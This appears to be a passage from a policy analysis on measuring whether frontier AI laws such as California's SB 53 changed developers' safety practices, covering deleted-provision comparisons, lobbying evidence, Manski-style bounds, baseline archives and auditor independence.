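A provision that legislators removed late in drafting can serve as a comparison, because it would have applied to the same companies over the same period as the provisions that passed. The evaluator needs the dated drafts and evidence of how far developers did what each kind of provision called for. Ideally, the provisions compared are similar in subject and cost, and few developers met either at baseline. If conduct then improves equally on both, an incident or pressure from customers is a more likely explanation than the law.

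SB 53 is a good candidate. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire third-party evaluators in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. The audit section was still in the draft that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlined in late August. Under the final law, developers need only disclose whether and to what extent they used outside evaluators.

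From January 2026, an evaluator could track how quickly developers start publishing the results of risk assessments, which SB 53 requires, and commissioning outside audits, which it doesn't. If both practices spread equally fast, SB 53 probably isn't the reason for either.

This comparison is useful only for a short period. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring audits, and that September six companies promised external audits in the White House accord. Any rise in auditing after mid-2026 could be a response to either, which leaves about six months of evidence reasonably free of their influence.

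The test can also cast doubt on an effect more easily than it can confirm one. Legislators often remove the provisions that companies find most expensive, and CSIS describes industry opposition to outside evaluation in California and New York. Companies would probably have been slower to adopt expensive practices anyway. If the practice of publishing risk results spreads faster than audits, the reason may be the law, or it may be that publishing is cheaper.

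Even equal improvement doesn't prove that the law had no effect. A developer that has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators may hire some to avoid an embarrassing answer. The law would then have influenced conduct that the struck-out provision would have covered, and the comparison would hide that effect.

Whistleblower protection allows a comparison within a single company. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects. A developer that gives the same new protections to the excluded workers may be following its own policy, whereas the law is a more likely cause if only the covered workers get them. But equal treatment would not rule out an effect of the law, because a company may find one policy for everyone easier to run.

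Some deleted clauses can't be used for this comparison. The final bill also removed the Attorney General's power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That clause required no particular practice from developers, so there is no conduct to compare.

### Opposition and spending as clues

A company's opposition to a provision can help an evaluator identify demanding requirements, especially where records of practice before the rule are poor. The evaluator collects lobbying papers, requests for exemptions and, if possible, internal budgets, and sorts them by provision and date. The evaluator then notes whether the company objected to the required conduct, to publishing information about it, or to the authority in charge.

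A company that gives up a benefit to avoid a clause, or spends heavily to remove it, has shown that the clause matters to it. Such opposition deserves more weight than a critical letter, which takes little effort to write. Requests for exemptions can be especially informative because they identify a particular duty and sometimes a particular model.

Spending also has to be broken down. Suppose a developer spends $10 million complying with a law, of which $9 million pays lawyers to describe tests it already ran and $1 million pays for new tests. Only the $1 million indicates a change in safety work. Bloomberg Law reported in November 2025 that companies preparing for SB 53 were struggling to protect their trade secrets. This suggests that some of the burden came from disclosure and would have existed even for a company with excellent safety practices.

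The method assumes that companies object sincerely and in proportion to the change they expect. They may exaggerate a rule's burden to win a concession, or leave the objections to a trade association. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a company might quietly accept a demanding clause if it doubts that anyone will check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

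The provisions that companies fight hardest may never take effect. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In such cases, the companies' opposition shows what the final rule left out, but is not evidence of what the rule achieved.

### Reporting bounds instead of one number

All these comparisons depend on a guess about what developers would otherwise have done. An evaluator can also report the full range of effects that the evidence allows. The economist Charles Manski pioneered this approach, which starts with no assumptions about the missing outcomes and then adds assumptions one at a time.

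Take a law that covers every developer and a requirement that each either meets or fails. Let *c* be the compliance rate and *n* the share that would have met the requirement without the law. The effect is *c* − *n*. Nobody observes *n*, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so

*c* − 1 ≤ effect ≤ *c*.

If 80 per cent comply, the effect could be anywhere from −20 to 80 percentage points. Whatever the compliance rate, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero.

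A voluntary code adds information about companies that stayed out, but the range doesn't shrink. Suppose a share *s* of developers sign. A share *a* of the signers and a share *b* of the refusers meet the requirement. Two quantities are missing: the share *x* of refusers that would have met it under the code, and the share *y* of signers that would have met it without the code. If refusing has left the refusers' conduct unaffected by the code, its average effect on all developers is

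*sa* + (1 − *s*)*x* − *sy* − (1 − *s*)*b*.

The value is lowest when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, and highest when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The difference between the two is (1 − *s*) + *s*, which is 1. Even if every signer complies and no refuser does, the lowest value is only zero.

Assumptions about developers' conduct narrow the range. Suppose a law covers five developers. A and B met its one requirement before anyone proposed the law. C began complying after the proposal but before the law took effect, D began after it took effect, and E still does not comply, so compliance is 80 per cent. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

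| Assumption added | Developers that would have met the requirement without the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 5 | −20 to 80 points |
| The law made no developer stop meeting it | 0 to 4 | 0 to 80 points |
| No backsliding without the law | 2 to 4 | 0 to 40 points |
| No anticipation | 3 to 4 | 0 to 20 points |
| No voluntary tightening after the start date | 3 | 20 points |

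The second row assumes a form of monotone treatment response, which the course notes *Manski Bounds* define as the condition that more treatment never lowers anyone's outcome. Under this assumption, E would also have failed without the law, since it fails with the law in place.

Assuming no backsliding, A and B would have kept up their practice without the law, so the law can account for at most C and D. If C also began for reasons unrelated to the law, only D remains. Assuming no anticipation does not narrow the estimate by itself, because C might have started voluntarily and later stopped without the law. The last row is the ordinary before-and-after estimate, and the table shows how many assumptions it needs.

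The assumption of no backsliding is the most doubtful. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises over the past two years. The group wants stricter law, but the revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier lend its claim some support. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. Without the assumption of no backsliding, the upper limit in the example returns to 80 points, even if nobody anticipated the law.

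Different requirements may justify different assumptions. A large developer is unlikely to withdraw its whole safety framework, so the assumption of no backsliding is fairly plausible for a requirement to have one. It is much less plausible for a burdensome promise within the framework.

Comparing companies that sign a voluntary code with those that refuse measures the code's effect on signers only if both groups would have behaved equally well without it. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* discusses methods, introduced by Manski and Pepper in 2000, that replace such equalities with weaker inequalities. Here, an evaluator could assume only that signers would have behaved at least as well as refusers without the code. The raw gap between the groups would then be an upper limit on the code's effect on its signers, because selection bias would be zero or positive. The assumption fails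 if the refuser is a careful company that objected to an unrelated clause.

Bounds don't correct errors in the underlying records, and with five developers, misclassifying one changes the compliance rate by 20 points. The range may also be too wide to settle a policy dispute. But legislators can see from a range of 0 to 80 points how much of a reported effect depends on assumptions.

### Fixing the baseline before the next rule

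Better records would narrow the bounds on a rule's effect without requiring stronger assumptions. Researchers should save developers' policies and test reports before anyone proposes a rule, choose their measures in advance, and check what developers do as well as what they publish.

The baseline date for SB 53 has to be earlier than many of the documents people would naturally use. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the transparency duties on 9 July 2025. The governor's working group had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) a month earlier, and developers had seen it in draft. Anthropic's May 2025 policy therefore predates the bill's transparency duties but not the draft recommendations behind them. An archive starting in 2023 would let researchers test whether their answer depends on the baseline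 date.

Archives should keep drafts as well as final versions. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Someone who had only the final framework could not tell that xAI had weakened its commitment, or that Grok 4's results might be why.

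Choosing measures in advance stops evaluators from picking whichever requirements happened to improve. It also avoids the problem with the transparency index, whose annual averages can't be compared because its questions changed. Stelling and colleagues keep their criteria fixed so that later scores will be comparable. Fixed measures can miss new risks, but researchers can add questions in a separate section and leave the original set unchanged.

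However, their scores measure documents, so a company with careful internal practices would score badly if its framework were vague, and one that made detailed promises could score well even if it followed through poorly. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SB 53, which it says provides "disclosure of intent" instead of verified compliance.

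An audit of conduct would sample model releases. For each one, the auditor could check when the company ran its risk tests, whether the results reached the person who approved the release, and whether the company fixed the problems it found. An audit before a rule exists requires the company's permission, so the sample may include too many companies that are confident of the result. Companies that know an auditor is coming may also improve their records, or their conduct itself.

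Researchers should start now with the measures in California's latest proposals. Besides the independent testing and emergency shutdowns described earlier, the governor's recommendations of 18 November would have the state set minimum safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

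Researchers could ask each developer today whether it has ever rehearsed a shutdown, how long one would take, and which decisions in AI research still need a person's approval. The answers would be an imperfect baseline, because Governor Newsom had already asked for ideas on shutdowns in September and developers were promising outside evaluation that month. But a record made in December 2026 would be far more useful than one reconstructed in 2028.

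### Who gathers the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the developers being evaluated. They write their safety frameworks, summarize their own risk assessments and decide what to report about incidents. Outside researchers who score these documents still rely on the developers' account.

Outside evaluators can also have ties to the companies they assess. SaferAI, the organisation behind the scores by Stelling and colleagues, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third of the twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so other researchers can check whether G42's score was too generous. The high score may not reflect bias, since SaferAI would naturally have recommended the practices it considers important.

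The Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53 raises a different problem because two of its contributors now work for developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (a writer) at Anthropic and Dean Ball (an advisory group member) at OpenAI. A later job can bias earlier work only if the contributor expected or wanted it at the time, and disclosing the job doesn't show whether they did. The guide had thirteen writers, so one person's interests may have had little influence on it. Even so, researchers who might want to work for a developer have some reason not to offend it.

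California's new rules for auditors address part of this. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own prior work, so an auditor in SaferAI's position could not audit G42's framework. Auditors also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. That rule applies to people who move from a company to its auditor, whereas Cuéllar and Ball moved from policy research to developers. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would cover moves in that direction, although it might discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming evaluators.

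People who help write a rule have a stake in its success. CSIS notes that the researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the EU code and co-wrote the California report. Such people know the text well and can explain what each clause was for. It would still be sensible for someone else to choose the measures and for two teams to score the same evidence without seeing each other's results.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. If the state gives researchers access, those files could give evaluators the record of developers' conduct they now lack. An executive order in September brought some of the auditor laws' deadlines forward by about a year, so the first records may arrive sooner. But neither law requires developers to be audited.

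### Few developers and many rules

Even with perfect records, an evaluator would have very few companies to study, and it isn't certain which ones the law covers. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, whereas CSIS counted only three models above the law's computing threshold in May 2026, made by xAI and OpenAI. The CSIS count relies on outside estimates of computing power and is probably too low, since Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with the law. Without knowing which companies are covered, an evaluator can't calculate a compliance rate with confidence or say which companies belong in the comparison group.

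Each method is limited by the small number of developers. A comparison of a rule's backers with other developers may have only one company on each side. If two developers adopt a provision that was struck out and three adopt one that was enacted, the difference is one company's decision. One large company's opposition can determine which clauses look demanding.

The rules also arrive too close together to separate their effects. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists state duties that begin in 2026, 2027 and 2028, along with the White House accord and several bills in Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor released a new version that also addresses recursive self-improvement in the same week that California published its proposals. If every large developer is subject to all these rules, comparing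 developers can't show which rule changed them.

Evaluators can partly separate the laws' effects by using differences between their texts. According to CSIS, New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California normally allows 15 days. If developers that used to take a week begin reporting to California within three days in January 2027, New York's law is a plausible cause. But California's proposals include a 48-hour deadline, so companies might instead be speeding up in anticipation of that. Evaluators should look for such differences before the later rule takes effect, because companies may then adopt the strictest version everywhere.

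### Rules that matter even if conduct stays the same

Someone could object that changes in safety practices are the wrong thing to measure. Even if no developer changes its practices, a law may be worthwhile because it makes existing promises enforceable or gives the government information it needs.

This objection is strong in the case of SB 53. In the legislative finding that *OmniCompliance-100K* reproduces, lawmakers also complained that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Lawmakers therefore knew that frameworks existed and wanted reporting to be standard and compulsory. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law's measures as "evidence-generating transparency". The Carnegie guide says the law should help with a dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those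 that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, a report from an always-complier, which would have reported anyway, can be as valuable as one from a company that the law had to compel.

Making safety commitments enforceable also has value. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Compulsory transparency holds developers to their commitments, and under SB 53 a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If developers keep their promises, this deterrent might never have a visible effect.

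But these benefits also depend on what would have happened without the rule. A fine deters a developer only if the developer might otherwise have broken its promise and believes that someone would find out. Verification is weak, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so a developer may doubt that it would be caught. Information is useful only if it is accurate and adds to what officials would have learned from published model cards, voluntary briefings or the press.

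An evaluation can test for these benefits separately. To test the information benefit, researchers could check, for a sample of incident reports, which facts officials already knew, how much earlier the reports reached officials than other sources would have, and whether officials acted differently because of the reports. To test enforceability, researchers could compare how a developer handles binding and voluntary commitments when both become expensive to keep. A law that changed no safety practice could still pass either test, and that result, rather than a high compliance rate, would be the evidence that it was worth having.
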